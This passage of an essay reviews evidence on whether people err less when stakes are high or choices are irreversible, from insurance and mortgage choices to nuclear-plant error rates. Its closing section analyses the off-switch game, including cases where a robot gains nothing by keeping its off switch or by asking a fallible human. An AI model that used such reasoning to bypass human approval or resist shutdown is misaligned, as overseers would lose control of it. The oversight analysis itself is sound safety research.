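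There is some evidence that practice helps. In the 1988–89 season, the Argentine league held a shootout after every drawn match and awarded a bonus point for winning it, so teams had good reason to train for them. Palacios-Huerta found that the team that kicked first won about 46% of 131 shootouts, with no significant advantage for either side. Van Ours and van Tuijl suggest that more training may also explain why the first team's advantage faded in the Dutch cup. Neither result is strong, because the Argentine sample is as small as the one that first suggested an advantage, and if Pipke is right, the first team may never have had much of an advantage for practice to remove.

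Important matches also tend to involve better opponents, who can make a player's task harder. A strong chess player sets more difficult problems, and Anderson and colleagues found that difficulty affects blunders more than a large difference in skill does. Finalists might therefore blunder more often than they did in earlier rounds even if they were concentrating harder. Penalty takers also face better goalkeepers in the later rounds of a cup. Darts and free throws are more trustworthy tests of pressure than most other sports because opponents don't make the throw harder, although we learn less from them about how people choose.

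Selection makes professionals look steadier under pressure than most people would be, while strong opponents make them look worse in big matches than they are. Comparing the same player at different moments of one match, as the darts researchers did, removes most of the effect of opponents but doesn't correct for selection. People who buy a house or choose a pension have usually had little practice, and nobody has selected them for doing it well.

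## Do households and firms avoid their most expensive mistakes?

Households choose insurance, mortgages and college courses, often with little practice and thousands of dollars at stake. To find out whether they take more care when a mistake costs more, researchers first have to identify the mistakes. The clearest cases are dominated options, such as an insurance plan that costs more than another available plan whatever happens.

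### Health plans that always cost more

Most American health plans have a deductible, an amount the patient pays for care each year before the insurer pays anything. A lower deductible usually means a higher premium. Suppose lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $600 to the yearly premium. An employee who stays healthy loses $600, and one who needs a lot of care saves $500 on the deductible but still loses $100. Because the employee loses money either way, neither poor health nor fear of risk is a reason to choose the lower deductible.

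Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor studied a menu like this at a large American firm in 2017. The firm's 23,894 employees could choose from 48 plans that differed only in their premiums and in how they divided the cost of care. Nearly every plan with a low deductible was worse than an otherwise identical plan with a high one, however much care the employee needed. Most employees chose one of these dominated plans and wasted an amount equal to 24% of their premiums. People chose in much the same way when the researchers gave them hypothetical choices from much simpler menus. The researchers concluded that people did not understand how insurance works, a bias that reading the menu more carefully might not correct.

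Other firms offered similar menus. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor used a national survey of employers to study firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimated that the high-deductible plan dominated the other one at roughly half of these firms.

Some employees also save too little for retirement to receive their employer's matching contribution. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses four years of records from a large public university to examine how this mistake is linked to choosing a dominated health plan. If errors were independent random noise, someone who made one of these mistakes would be no more likely than anyone else to make the other.

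These studies show that many people make expensive mistakes. Everyone at a firm faces much the same prices, so we can't tell from them whether the same people would make even more mistakes if each one cost less.

### Mortgages that people don't refinance

About 90% of American mortgages have an interest rate that stays fixed for 30 years. When market rates fall, a household can refinance by taking out a new loan at the lower rate to pay off the old one. Refinancing involves fees, and a household that does it too early may miss a still lower rate. Under reasonable assumptions, the rate has to fall by one to two percentage points before refinancing makes sense.

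Keys, Pope and Pope (2014), in *Failure to Refinance*, examined about a million mortgages that were active in December 2010, when a new loan cost 4.3%. Many households would have liked to refinance but couldn't, because their credit was poor or their house had lost value. The researchers removed these households in steps:

| Households included | Share that should have refinanced but hadn't |
|---|---|
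| All | 41% |
| Good credit and a loan below 90% of the home's value at the start | 31% |
| Also never late with a payment | 28% |
| Also a loan below 90% of the home's current value | 23% |
| Also below 90% when counting any other loans on the home | 20% |

The median household in the last group was paying $160 a month too much, or about $45,000 over the rest of the loan. The loss was about $11,500 after allowing for fees, taxes, the chance of moving and the lower value of future money. Rates then fell further, to 3.35% in late 2012, which made waiting even more expensive. By then, 40% of these households were still in the same house with the same loan.

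Some of these households may have been unable to get a new loan because they had lost a job. The data did not include current incomes, but the share that failed to refinance was almost the same in the counties with the lowest unemployment (19%) as in those with the highest (20%).

Keys and colleagues had better evidence from a nonprofit lender in Chicago, which wrote to borrowers it had already approved for a cheaper loan. The borrowers knew the lender and didn't have to pay anything up front. In 2011, 16% of 446 households accepted. Those who accepted saved $24,500 over the life of the loan, and the median household that didn't respond gave up $17,700. In 2012, when the lender offered a lower rate to 140 households, 24% accepted. Those who accepted typically saved $29,900, and those who didn't typically gave up $24,700.

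Households with more to gain were therefore somewhat more likely to accept, but many of the others had almost as much to gain. These lifetime sums also overstate the stakes. If we scale them down in the same proportion as the national figures, the $17,700 becomes about $4,500, which is still a lot to lose by ignoring a letter.

Random noise alone can't explain such a low response, because with only random errors, more than half of people would still accept an offer that benefits them. Something must have pushed most borrowers away from accepting. The researchers reached 32 of the households that had not accepted a third offer in 2013. Up to a quarter of them had not opened the letter. Of those who had opened it, just over a third had meant to call and never did, and another third thought the savings were too small.

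A borrower who throws away a letter unopened can't respond to the savings it offers. Rational inattention theory allows for this, because people have to decide how much attention to pay before they know what they will find. If they expect junk mail, they will miss a large saving as easily as a small one. The lender stated the savings more directly in some of the 2013 letters. This made no detectable difference, but fewer than ten households in each group refinanced, so the test could have missed a large effect.

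### College applicants who turn down free tuition

College applications are a better test, because the same mistake can cost one applicant thousands of dollars and another nothing. In Hungary, about 100,000 people a year apply through a central system. They rank the programmes they want, and the system admits each applicant to the highest programme on their list that their score qualifies them for. Many programmes come with or without free tuition, and applicants rank the two versions separately.

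Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, studied applicants who could list the same programme with tuition fees, without them, or both. They looked for applicants who listed only the version with fees or ranked it above the free one. These applicants gave up a chance of free tuition and gained nothing, because adding the free version costs nothing and an applicant who misses the score for it can still get the version with fees. In the paper as published five years later, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, 11% of applicants had made this mistake.

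The expected cost of the mistake is the tuition multiplied by the applicant's chance of qualifying for the free version. The median programme charged $3,800 for three years, so the mistake costs an applicant with a 50% chance $1,900 on average, and an applicant with a 1% chance $38.

In December 2011, the government suddenly cut the number of free places in some fields, for example from 4,900 to 250 in business and economics. Free places became much harder to get, so leaving out the free version cost less on average. In the affected fields, the share of applications from high-school seniors with this mistake rose from 5.5% in 2011 to 24.7% in 2013. In other fields it hardly changed.

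Shorrer and Sóvágó considered other explanations for the rise. The reform also required students with free tuition to work in Hungary for some years after graduating, which might have put some applicants off the free places. But mistakes did not increase in medicine, where this requirement should have mattered more because Hungarian doctors often emigrate. A more serious difficulty is that applicants who can't afford tuition never list the paid version, so they never make this mistake. If they moved to other fields after the cuts, the mistake rate in the affected fields would rise even if nobody became more careless. On the most pessimistic assumptions, this would reduce the estimated effect of the reform from about 19 percentage points to about 10.

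Their other test avoids both problems by comparing programmes on the same person's list before the reform. Applicants made the mistake more often with programmes whose free places were harder to get. A 10-percentile increase in a programme's selectivity raised the mistake rate by 0.39 percentage points, compared with an average rate of only 2.2%. Since each comparison involves one person filling in one form, differences between people in intelligence, wealth or understanding of the rules can't explain the pattern.

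This is some of the best evidence outside the laboratory that people make fewer mistakes when they expect them to cost more. Applicants from richer families also made the mistake more often, as we would expect if free tuition mattered less to them. But some applicants may leave out the free version because they hate being rejected, and they would also do this more often when a place is hard to get. If so, their choice reflects a preference and may not be a mistake.

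Applicants also misjudged their chances. Between 12% and 19% of these choices cost someone free tuition, and the average loss in those cases was $6,600. Averaged over everyone who made the mistake, the loss was between $800 and $1,200 each, which they could have avoided by adding one line to a form. People can respond sensibly to the stakes they perceive and still lose a lot of money because they perceive them wrongly.

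Applicants in the Australian state of Victoria made a similar mistake. Many courses there came in a full-fee version at about A$17,000 a year and an otherwise identical subsidised version at about A$7,000. *Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) found that 1,009 applicants in 2007 listed a full-fee course without the subsidised one, although they had room on their lists for both. They were 35% of those who listed any such full-fee course. The omission changed where only 14 to 201 of them ended up, depending on how high they would have ranked the missing course.

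Harmless mistakes would be common even if people made them at random, because most applicants have no chance at the most selective courses, so their frequency alone doesn't show that people avoid the mistakes that matter. Better evidence comes from how applicants revised their lists. As the deadline approached, more of them left out a subsidised course, but fewer did so in a way that harmed them. Artemov and colleagues also looked at applicants whose exam results were better than their earlier work had predicted. These applicants could get into more courses and so had more chances to make a harmful omission, yet they made fewer.

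Psychology graduates in Israel apply to master's programmes through a national match, whose organisers repeatedly told them to rank programmes in the order they preferred. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, found that 137 of 704 relevant lists (19.5%) nevertheless placed an unfunded position above the funded one in the same programme, or left the funded one out. Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to do this.

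Those applicants had less to lose, but they may also have been worse at understanding the rules. To separate these explanations, Hassidim and colleagues reexamined a laboratory experiment in which people ranked cash prizes and knew roughly how early their turn to receive one would come. Nearly 30% of the lists ranked a smaller prize above a larger one. People who expected a late turn, and so had little hope of the best prizes, made more of these errors.

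### Bidders in the Texas electricity market

We might expect firms to do better than households, since they can hire specialists and wasteful firms lose business to competitors. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, tested this in Texas, where power companies bid every hour to supply more or less electricity than they had planned. Each bid was a schedule of how much the company would supply at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller knew each company's generating costs, so they could work out the most profitable schedule and compare it with the one the company submitted.

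Companies with a lot to sell came close to the best schedule. Small ones asked for prices that rose much too steeply with the quantity, so they sold little extra power even when it would have been profitable. Traders in the market said this was because a good trading operation has a large fixed cost. For example, a trading desk that costs $1 million a year and raises a company's profit in this market by 20% pays for itself only if the company already earns more than $5 million a year there.

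The effort model applies here too, but with a fixed cost instead of one that grows with effort. Accuracy therefore jumps once the stakes are high enough to justify a trading desk. A small company that bids badly may be doing the best it can for its owners, since better bidding would cost more than it earned. But its bids can still be bad for everyone else. Hortaçsu and Puller found that the small companies' steep bids wasted more resources than the large companies' deliberate use of their power to raise prices.

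Size is an imperfect measure of stakes, however. The two largest companies were former monopoly utilities that had run power plants in Texas for years, and they may have had better staff for reasons unrelated to how much they could earn in this auction. The small companies also improved by about 10% a year, which looks more like learning than a response to stakes. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) later modelled companies in the same market as differing in how well they reason about their rivals' bids. Such differences in ability could produce the same gap between companies even if they all had the same amount at stake.

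### Raising the tax to test attention

Researchers can rule out such differences by assigning the stakes at random. American shops usually add sales tax at the till, so shoppers have to work it out themselves. In an online shopping experiment published in 2018, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones randomly assigned 2,998 people to face no tax, their ordinary local tax, or three times that tax.

We can measure attention by how much a tax lowers the shelf price that people will accept. Someone who would pay $10.80 for a product without tax should accept a shelf price of no more than $10 when the tax is 8%. If they accept up to $10.60, they have lowered their limit by 20 cents instead of 80, so they have taken a quarter of the tax into account.

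On average, people reacted to ordinary taxes as if the taxes were 25% of their true size. When the taxes were three times as large, that percentage nearly doubled. People evidently noticed that more was at stake and took more care, as the effort model predicts.

But shoppers still overlooked more money when the tax was higher. A shopper who notices a quarter of an 80-cent tax overlooks 60 cents, while one who notices half of a $2.40 tax overlooks $1.20. Overlooking part of the tax does harm only when it leads someone to buy a thing that isn't worth its full price. Overlooking more causes more of these purchases and makes the worst of them worse, so the average loss grows roughly with the square of the overlooked amount. Tripling the tax therefore roughly quadrupled the average loss, even though shoppers noticed twice as large a share of the tax.

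In a later experiment, Morrison and Taubinsky varied the tax for the same shoppers over time. Some people consistently reacted too little to taxes and others too much, and higher stakes reduced both errors. It seems likely that people used a rough guess when the tax was small and did the arithmetic when it was large. If a higher tax had instead made everyone give more weight to taxes, the people who already overreacted would have overreacted more.

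### What a model fitted to real choices can show

Most decisions outside the laboratory involve no dominated option, and nobody has varied the stakes. Economists then usually fit a random-utility model to what people chose. A well-known case is Medicare Part D, under which older Americans choose among dozens of private plans that cover prescription drugs. Each plan charges a premium, and members also pay part of the price of their drugs. In 2011, Abaluck and Gruber fitted a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

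value of a plan = −a × premium − b × expected drug costs + c × other features + random disturbance

If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, this is the Boltzmann model extended to many options. A computer finds the values of a, b and c under which people's actual choices are most likely.

A dollar spent on premiums is worth the same as a dollar spent on drugs, so people should give the two equal weight when choosing a plan. Abaluck and Gruber found that people gave much more weight to premiums. They also found that people paid more for features such as a low deductible than the effect on their own costs justified. They estimated that people would have been 27% better off if everyone had chosen rationally.

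A comparison of a with b can reveal a bias. It can't reveal whether people make fewer errors when errors cost more, because the formula assumes that they do. Suppose half of a group of people could save $100 by choosing the right plan and the other half could save $1,000, and that 20% of each half choose wrongly. In these data, the error rate doesn't depend on the stakes at all. If we nevertheless fit the Boltzmann formula, the best-fitting β is about 0.0016 per dollar:

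| Saving from the better plan | True error rate | Error rate in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 46% |
| $1,000 | 20% | 17% |

The fitted β is positive, and with enough data it will be statistically significant. A researcher who looked only at β would conclude that large errors are rarer than small ones. The model also matches the average loss of $110 per person, but it attributes too much of that loss to small errors and too little to large ones. Comparing predicted and actual error rates at each level of savings would reveal the problem, as Regan's comparison did in chess.

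That check works only if the researcher knows what each plan is worth to the person choosing it. Suppose nobody makes errors, but people differ in how much they like a plan's brand or its local pharmacy, and they pay extra for the plan they like only if it is worth the money to them. For a certain distribution of tastes, 38% of people choose a plan that costs $100 more and 0.7% choose one that costs $1,000 more, exactly as a Boltzmann model with a β of 0.005 per dollar predicts. This is a demand curve, with fewer people buying something as its price rises, but a researcher whose model leaves out the brand and the pharmacy will mistake it for errors that become rarer as they get more expensive.

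Economists have argued over how many choices of Medicare plan are mistakes. In 2016, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers found that 79% of choices were consistent with basic rules of sensible choice, if we allow that people may care about things the model leaves out. They also found that a version of the model without psychological biases predicted new choices better. Abaluck and Gruber replied that tests of consistency are bound to miss many mistakes, because a plan passes if it has any advantage that somebody might value, even if the person who chose it never considered that advantage. Both points seem right, and more data of the same kind won't settle how much of the unexplained variation in choices is error.

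Following the same people over time helps a little. Ketcham, Lucarelli and colleagues reported in 2012 that people in their sample overspent by $298 less in the second year of the programme than in the first, and that the biggest overspenders improved the most. We would expect this if large losses prompt people to act. But overspending in any one year is partly bad luck, such as an unexpected prescription, and people with the worst luck one year will usually do better the next whatever they do. Abaluck and Gruber studied choices over a longer period and found little sign of learning.

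Harmless errors can also mislead researchers. Artemov and colleagues simulated college applicants whose preferences followed a logit model and who left out colleges they had no hope of getting into. An analysis that took their lists at face value assumed that applicants liked every missing college less than the ones they listed. As a result, it underestimated how much applicants liked popular and small colleges, which are the hardest to get into, and how much a policy of giving priority to disadvantaged applicants would help them. Assuming only that each applicant ended up at the college they liked most among those that would take them gave much more accurate results, because that assumption still holds when the omissions are harmless.

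The Hungarian lists and the tax experiments avoid most of these problems. In both, researchers judged choices by a standard that didn't come from the fitted model, and the cost of a mistake varied for reasons other than people's tastes. The studies of dominated health plans have such a standard but lack the variation in cost. Researchers could get that variation by comparing similar employees at different firms, since the amount an employee loses by choosing a dominated plan depends on how the employer sets its premiums.

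Even then, they would have to take into account that an employee can usually switch plans the following year. A household that ignores a refinancing offer can often find another one later. People may tolerate an expensive mistake for a while because they believe they can correct it later.

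## Are people more careful when a choice cannot be undone?

A household with a poor health plan can usually switch the next year, but one that regrets selling its house can rarely buy it back. Irreversibility widens the payoff gap and also makes information more valuable before the choice, because learning the truth afterwards no longer helps. People should therefore wait longer and find out more before an irreversible choice, if they can.

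### The value of waiting

Suppose someone has to choose between options A and B. One is worth 10 and the other nothing, and the person thinks A has a 70% chance of being the good one. Waiting a week reveals which one is good but lowers the payoff by 1. If the choice is final, taking A now is worth 7 on average and waiting is worth 9, so the person should wait.

Now suppose the person can switch after a week at a cost of 2. Taking A immediately leads to a switch 30% of the time, so it is worth 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 on average. Waiting is still worth 9, so the delay is no longer worthwhile. In this example, waiting pays whenever

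chance of choosing wrongly × cost of the mistake > cost of waiting

where the cost of the mistake is 10 if the choice is final and 2 if the person can switch. The two sides are equal when a mistake costs about 3.3.

A sensible person in this example starts with the wrong option 30% of the time when they can switch, and never when they can't. People who often make wrong first choices may therefore be using good judgement about what is worth checking.

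The Boltzmann model can produce the same pattern if waiting counts as a third option. With β equal to 1, the person waits 88% of the time when the choice is final and ends up with the wrong option 4% of the time. When they can switch, they wait 32% of the time and start with the wrong option 29% of the time. But if the choice is final and they can't wait, they get the wrong option 31% of the time. The higher stakes improve accuracy here almost entirely by making the person wait more often.

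Economists first worked out the value of waiting in the case of investments. Suppose a factory costs $10 million to build and is worth $12 million today, but next year it will be worth either $18 million or $6 million, with equal chances. Building now earns $2 million. Waiting a year and building only if the value rises earns $8 million half the time, or $4 million on average, ignoring interest. McDonald and Siegel calculated in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that under ordinary conditions it can be best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

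*Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a shopper who chooses between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. If exchanges are free, the shopper picks one without investigating. As exchanges become more expensive, the shopper investigates more before choosing and is more likely to pick the familiar product. Making a choice harder to undo can therefore change which option a perfectly rational person takes, and a researcher who ignored the cost of exchanges could mistake this for a bias against new things.

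### Experiments on reversible and irreversible choices

People seem to understand that flexibility is worth more when they expect to learn something. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) had people choose a portfolio and later an investment. Those who expected more information before the second choice kept more options open in the first, as theory predicts.

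People also believe that irreversible decisions deserve more work. Huffman (1978), in *The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior*, asked 40 students to imagine making eight business decisions, such as which of two employees to lay off. Some of the decisions were permanent and others were reversible. On 100-point scales, the students rated permanent decisions as needing more effort (66.5, compared with 59.3 for reversible ones), more analysis (66.6, compared with 61.2) and more time (by about 9 points). But irreversibility did not significantly affect how suitable they thought a rule of thumb or a formal calculation would be.

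In a second experiment, 50 business students read short descriptions of decisions and rated a formal method as more suitable than an informal one when the decision was irreversible. They also rated getting the decision right as more valuable when it was irreversible (4.2 on a six-point scale) than when it was reversible (3.5). The importance of the decision, and whether the decision-maker would have to justify it, affected this rating more. The decisions were hypothetical, and each student saw both reversible and irreversible ones, so the students may have guessed what difference the researcher expected. Huffman did not measure how long anyone took over a real choice or whether they chose well.

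*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* similarly reports that people were more likely to put off a decision when it was important, unless one option was clearly better than the other. That exception makes sense, because waiting has no value if nothing a person might learn would change the choice. But important decisions aren't always irreversible, and people who put off a decision may not use the extra time well.

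Most research on reversibility is instead about how people feel after choosing. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught students to print photographs and then had each give up one of two favourite prints. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, and others couldn't. Those who could swap liked the print they had kept less than those who couldn't, although other students had predicted that being able to swap would make no difference. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of an outcome once they know they are stuck with it.

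We can learn very little about errors from this finding, because neither print was objectively better and people can be content with a bad choice, such as a poor pension, for years. The experimenter also told students whose choice was final to take their time because they couldn't change their minds later, so even a difference in how long they took would not have shown that people slow down without being told to.

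Later studies looked at how reversible choices affect people's thinking. *Keeping one's options open* found that reversible choices reduced people's working memory and increased their regret. This might hurt their performance on later tasks, but it doesn't show that they had chosen badly. In *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014), reversible choices made people relatively more concerned with avoiding losses than with making gains, which complicates the idea that people are most cautious when they can't go back. One of the paper's five studies measured speed and accuracy, but as signs of motivation rather than to test whether people had chosen correctly.

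There is very little direct evidence either way on whether people make fewer errors when a choice is irreversible. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review of this research, notes that people generally expect to make better decisions when they can reverse them, but the consistent findings it reports are about satisfaction and regret. A direct test of care would give people a task with a known right answer, let half of them change their answer later, and compare how long each group took and how often they were right the first time. None of these experiments did this. *Having second thoughts* (2013), a doctoral thesis, noted that very few studies had examined the consequences of reversibility at all.

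### Learning when to invest

There is better evidence on whether people wait long enough before an irreversible step. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave people an investment opportunity whose value moved up and down at random on a screen. They could pay a fixed cost at any moment to receive the current value, but they could not undo the investment, and the opportunity might disappear before they acted. The best policy is to invest when the value first reaches

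V* = (1 + w*) × C

where C is the cost and w* is the extra margin that makes it worth giving up the chance to wait. The margin depends on how fast the value tends to rise, how much it fluctuates and how likely the opportunity is to disappear.

When the best margin was low, people on average invested close to the right time. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, although they waited for higher values when the best margin was higher. They approached the best policy only in the last 20 of 80 rounds. In an experiment with 114 students, Yavas and Sirmans also found that people invested too early.

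The working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, describes how the 69 participants learned. They reliably adjusted after losses from investing too early. Missed opportunities had a larger effect on average, but reactions to them varied much more from person to person. Simulations of this kind of learning came close to the best policy. Even so, participants responded too little to changes in how much the value fluctuated and how likely the opportunity was to disappear.

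So people had some sense that waiting was valuable, but they underestimated its value until they had practised. The investment was irreversible in every round, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been less careful if they could have sold it back. Outside the laboratory, few people get 60 practice rounds at a decision like buying a home.

### Large decisions come up rarely

In *Misbehaving*, a history of behavioural economics, Thaler (2015) argued that the decisions with the highest stakes are usually the ones people make least often. Most people buy milk every week but choose a career or a spouse only a few times. Thaler therefore saw a conflict between two arguments that critics of behavioural economics often made, that people would choose well if the stakes were high enough and that people learn from experience. If practice is what makes people choose well, they should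 choose worse as the stakes rise.

People also get poor feedback on choices they cannot undo. A shopper who buys sour milk finds out the next morning, but someone who chose the wrong career may never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

The usual reply is that people can make up for a lack of practice with time and advice. A couple buying their first house can spend months looking and hire a surveyor who has inspected thousands of houses.

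But people don't always realise they need advice, as the Nairobi students' misplaced confidence suggests, and they also have to know whom to trust. As Thaler points out, someone who can't choose a sensible retirement portfolio may not be much better at choosing a financial adviser, and many advisers earn more from some recommendations than from others. Time doesn't help much if people don't use it, and some of the mortgage borrowers in Chicago didn't open the lender's letter. Governments sometimes impose a delay instead of relying on people to take one, as with mandatory waiting periods for medical procedures and gun purchases (Grossmann, 2025, *Paternalism and Deliberation*).

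Thaler's argument is therefore strongest for rare choices that look easy, because people seldom seek help with a problem they think they have solved. It is weaker for choices such as major surgery, where a specialist is involved anyway and patients often ask for a second opinion.

### Emergencies in nuclear power plants

In an emergency, people may face an irreversible choice without either practice or time. Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have to put a number on how often operators will fail in these conditions. An early method, called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), lists estimated error rates for many specific tasks. A simpler one, SPAR-H, starts with an error rate of 1 in 100 for working out what is wrong and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. It then multiplies these rates by factors for the conditions. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The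 Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, give these values:

| Condition | Multiplier | Error rate, diagnosis | Error rate, action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stress and time | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| High stress | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Extra time | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Inadequate time | None | 100% | 100% |

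An operator under extreme stress with barely enough time would misdiagnose the problem 1% × 5 × 10 = 50% of the time.

SPAR-H is almost the opposite of the Boltzmann model. None of its eight factors lowers the error rate when an accident would be worse. A worse accident can affect the result only indirectly, for example by putting operators under more stress, which raises the error rate. Lack of time can raise it further. Having "barely adequate" time for diagnosis, which corresponds to 20 minutes in THERP instead of the normal 30, multiplies the error rate by 10, twice the multiplier for extreme stress. The multiplier for diagnosis is also 10 for an operator with little training, and it is 50 for one without a written procedure. The large effect of poor preparation fits Thaler's concern about unfamiliar decisions.

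However, these numbers are weak evidence about how people behave. SPAR-H takes its stress multipliers from THERP's figures for skilled workers, and uses expert judgement where its designers found no suitable figures. THERP puts the error rate for diagnosis under extreme stress at 25%, five times the SPAR-H figure. According to the THERP handbook, there is little data on extreme stress because such experiments are difficult and raise ethical problems. Boring and Blackman add that the factors may not multiply and may not be independent of each other. An operator with too little time is likely to be stressed as a result, so multiplying by both factors could count the same difficulty twice.

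The multipliers are best read as cautious assumptions for disaster planning. They show that engineers don't count on high stakes to prevent errors, but they don't measure how much more often operators fail when the danger is real.

### Wrongful death sentences

Courts make some of the most serious irreversible decisions, and they have time and expert advice. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Of the 7,482 people sentenced between 1973 and 2004, courts and governors had exonerated 117, or 1.6%, by the end of 2004.

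The true share must be higher, because proving a prisoner innocent often takes many years, and many prisoners leave death row before anyone does. Courts resentence many of them to life in prison, and lawyers and judges then give their cases much less attention. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method doctors use when patients drop out of a study, to estimate the share of prisoners who would be exonerated if everyone remained under threat of execution. They estimated 4.1% after 21 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

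An error rate of 4% is high for death sentences, given how many safeguards they have. To find out whether the stakes make juries more careful, we would need to compare it with the rate for lesser crimes, but people search much less thoroughly for those errors. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, yet they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. This could be because courts make far more mistakes in capital cases or because people discover a far larger share of them.

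More scrutiny alone could produce this kind of gap. Suppose 4% of convictions are wrong both in murder cases that end in a death sentence and in burglary cases. If lawyers uncover half of the wrongful convictions in the murder cases but only 1% of those in the burglary cases, the known error rates will be 2% and 0.04%. Juries would appear to err 50 times as often in the murder cases, even though they were equally accurate in both.

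Capital cases also differ from lesser ones in difficulty. A murder victim can't identify the killer, and the police are under more pressure to make an arrest, so juries in capital cases could be more careful and still convict more innocent people. To separate the effect of care from the effects of difficulty and scrutiny, researchers would have to compare cases with similar evidence and re-examine the lesser convictions as thoroughly as lawyers re-examine death sentences.

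## What this means for AI systems that rely on human choices

Some AI systems ask a person for approval before they act, so they depend on that person to decide correctly when a mistake would be disastrous. Others infer people's preferences from their choices. Designers of both kinds need a model of human error, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot built to serve a person's interests should let that person switch it off. In their game, the robot can take an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U, which may be negative. Acting at once yields U, and switching itself off yields zero. The robot can also propose the action and wait for the person, who knows U, to allow it or switch the robot off.

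If the person never makes mistakes, asking is at least as good as either alternative, because the person allows the action when it helps and stops it when it does harm. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either. But if the person's decision is unrelated to U, asking can't beat the better of the other two options, and the robot has no reason to keep the switch working. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

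Most people fall somewhere in between. The paper represents them with a person who "occasionally makes the wrong decision in 'unimportant' situations":

P(person allows the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/T))

T is the temperature, so this is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/T. (The paper itself writes β for the temperature, so a higher β there means more noise.)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then assume that the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Compared with the better of the other two options, asking gains

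σ² × average slope of the approval curve − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the robot

where overruling means choosing the opposite of the robot's best guess. Asking is therefore worth more when the robot is less certain and when the person's answers depend more sharply on U. With μ at 1, σ at 2 and T at 1, the gain is about 0.21.

### A ceiling on the damage

Suppose the proposed action would do harm u. The person allows it with probability 1/(1 + exp(u/T)), so the expected loss from their decision is

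u / (1 + exp(u/T))

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(u/T) × (u/T − 1) = 1, so the expected loss peaks at 0.28T, when u is about 1.28T. Beyond that point, the chance of a mistake falls faster than the harm grows. Under this model, asking about an action that would kill a thousand people is therefore safer than asking about one that would waste a few dollars.

This ceiling comes entirely from the formula. If the person answers at random 10% of the time, they err at least 5% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.05u, which is 5 for a harm of 100 and 50 for a harm of 1,000. The expected loss would be even higher if the error rate fell as slowly as in Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's game. A person who allowed 27% of actions with a harm of 1 would then allow 18% of those with a harm of 100, for an expected loss of 18.

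The normal distribution may also understate how serious lapses are. In the example with μ at 1 and σ at 2, the probability of a harm greater than 5 is about one in 740, so adding 10% random answers only reduces the gain from asking from 0.21 to 0.14. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that neither the normal distribution nor the Boltzmann formula is a natural assumption in many cases. Their version of the game allows any beliefs about U and separate error rates for good and harmful actions.

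### When asking is still worthwhile

A fallible person can still be well worth asking. Suppose T is 1 and the action is worth +2 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 on average. A Boltzmann human allows the good action 88% of the time and practically never allows the disaster, so asking is worth 1.74. With 10% random answers, the person allows the good action 84% of the time and the disaster 5% of the time, and asking is worth

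0.99 × 2 × 0.843 − 0.01 × 100 × 0.05 = 1.62

How bad would the person have to be before the robot did better by acting alone? In the model of Wängberg and colleagues, asking beats acting when the harm that the person prevents is larger than the benefit that they block by mistake:

P(harmful) × harm × P(person stops it) > P(good) × benefit × P(person stops it)

In the example, asking has an advantage only if the person stops the disaster at least about twice as often as the good action. The person who answers randomly 10% of the time stops the good action 16% of the time. At that rate, asking loses its advantage only if they allow the disaster more than 69% of the time.

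Bias can make people wrong more than half the time in a yes-or-no decision, which random noise alone can't do. In Nairobi, around 90% of answers to the mammography problem, stated in percentages, were wrong even when a month's income depended on them. Stopping an action is easier than calculating a probability, so the comparison is loose. But if people could recognise a disastrous action only by reasoning of that kind, many might confidently approve it.

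Lapses matter more when the robot has to choose between asking and doing nothing. Suppose the same two outcomes are equally likely, so that acting at once is worth −49. Asking a Boltzmann human is worth 0.88, and would be worth the same if the possible harm were a million. If the human instead answers at random 10% of the time, asking is worth −1.66, and the robot should switch itself off without asking. A system designed around the Boltzmann model would therefore send people proposals that might be extremely dangerous whenever they might also be useful, because the model implies that people will reject all the dangerous ones.

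### How the wrong error model distorts learned values

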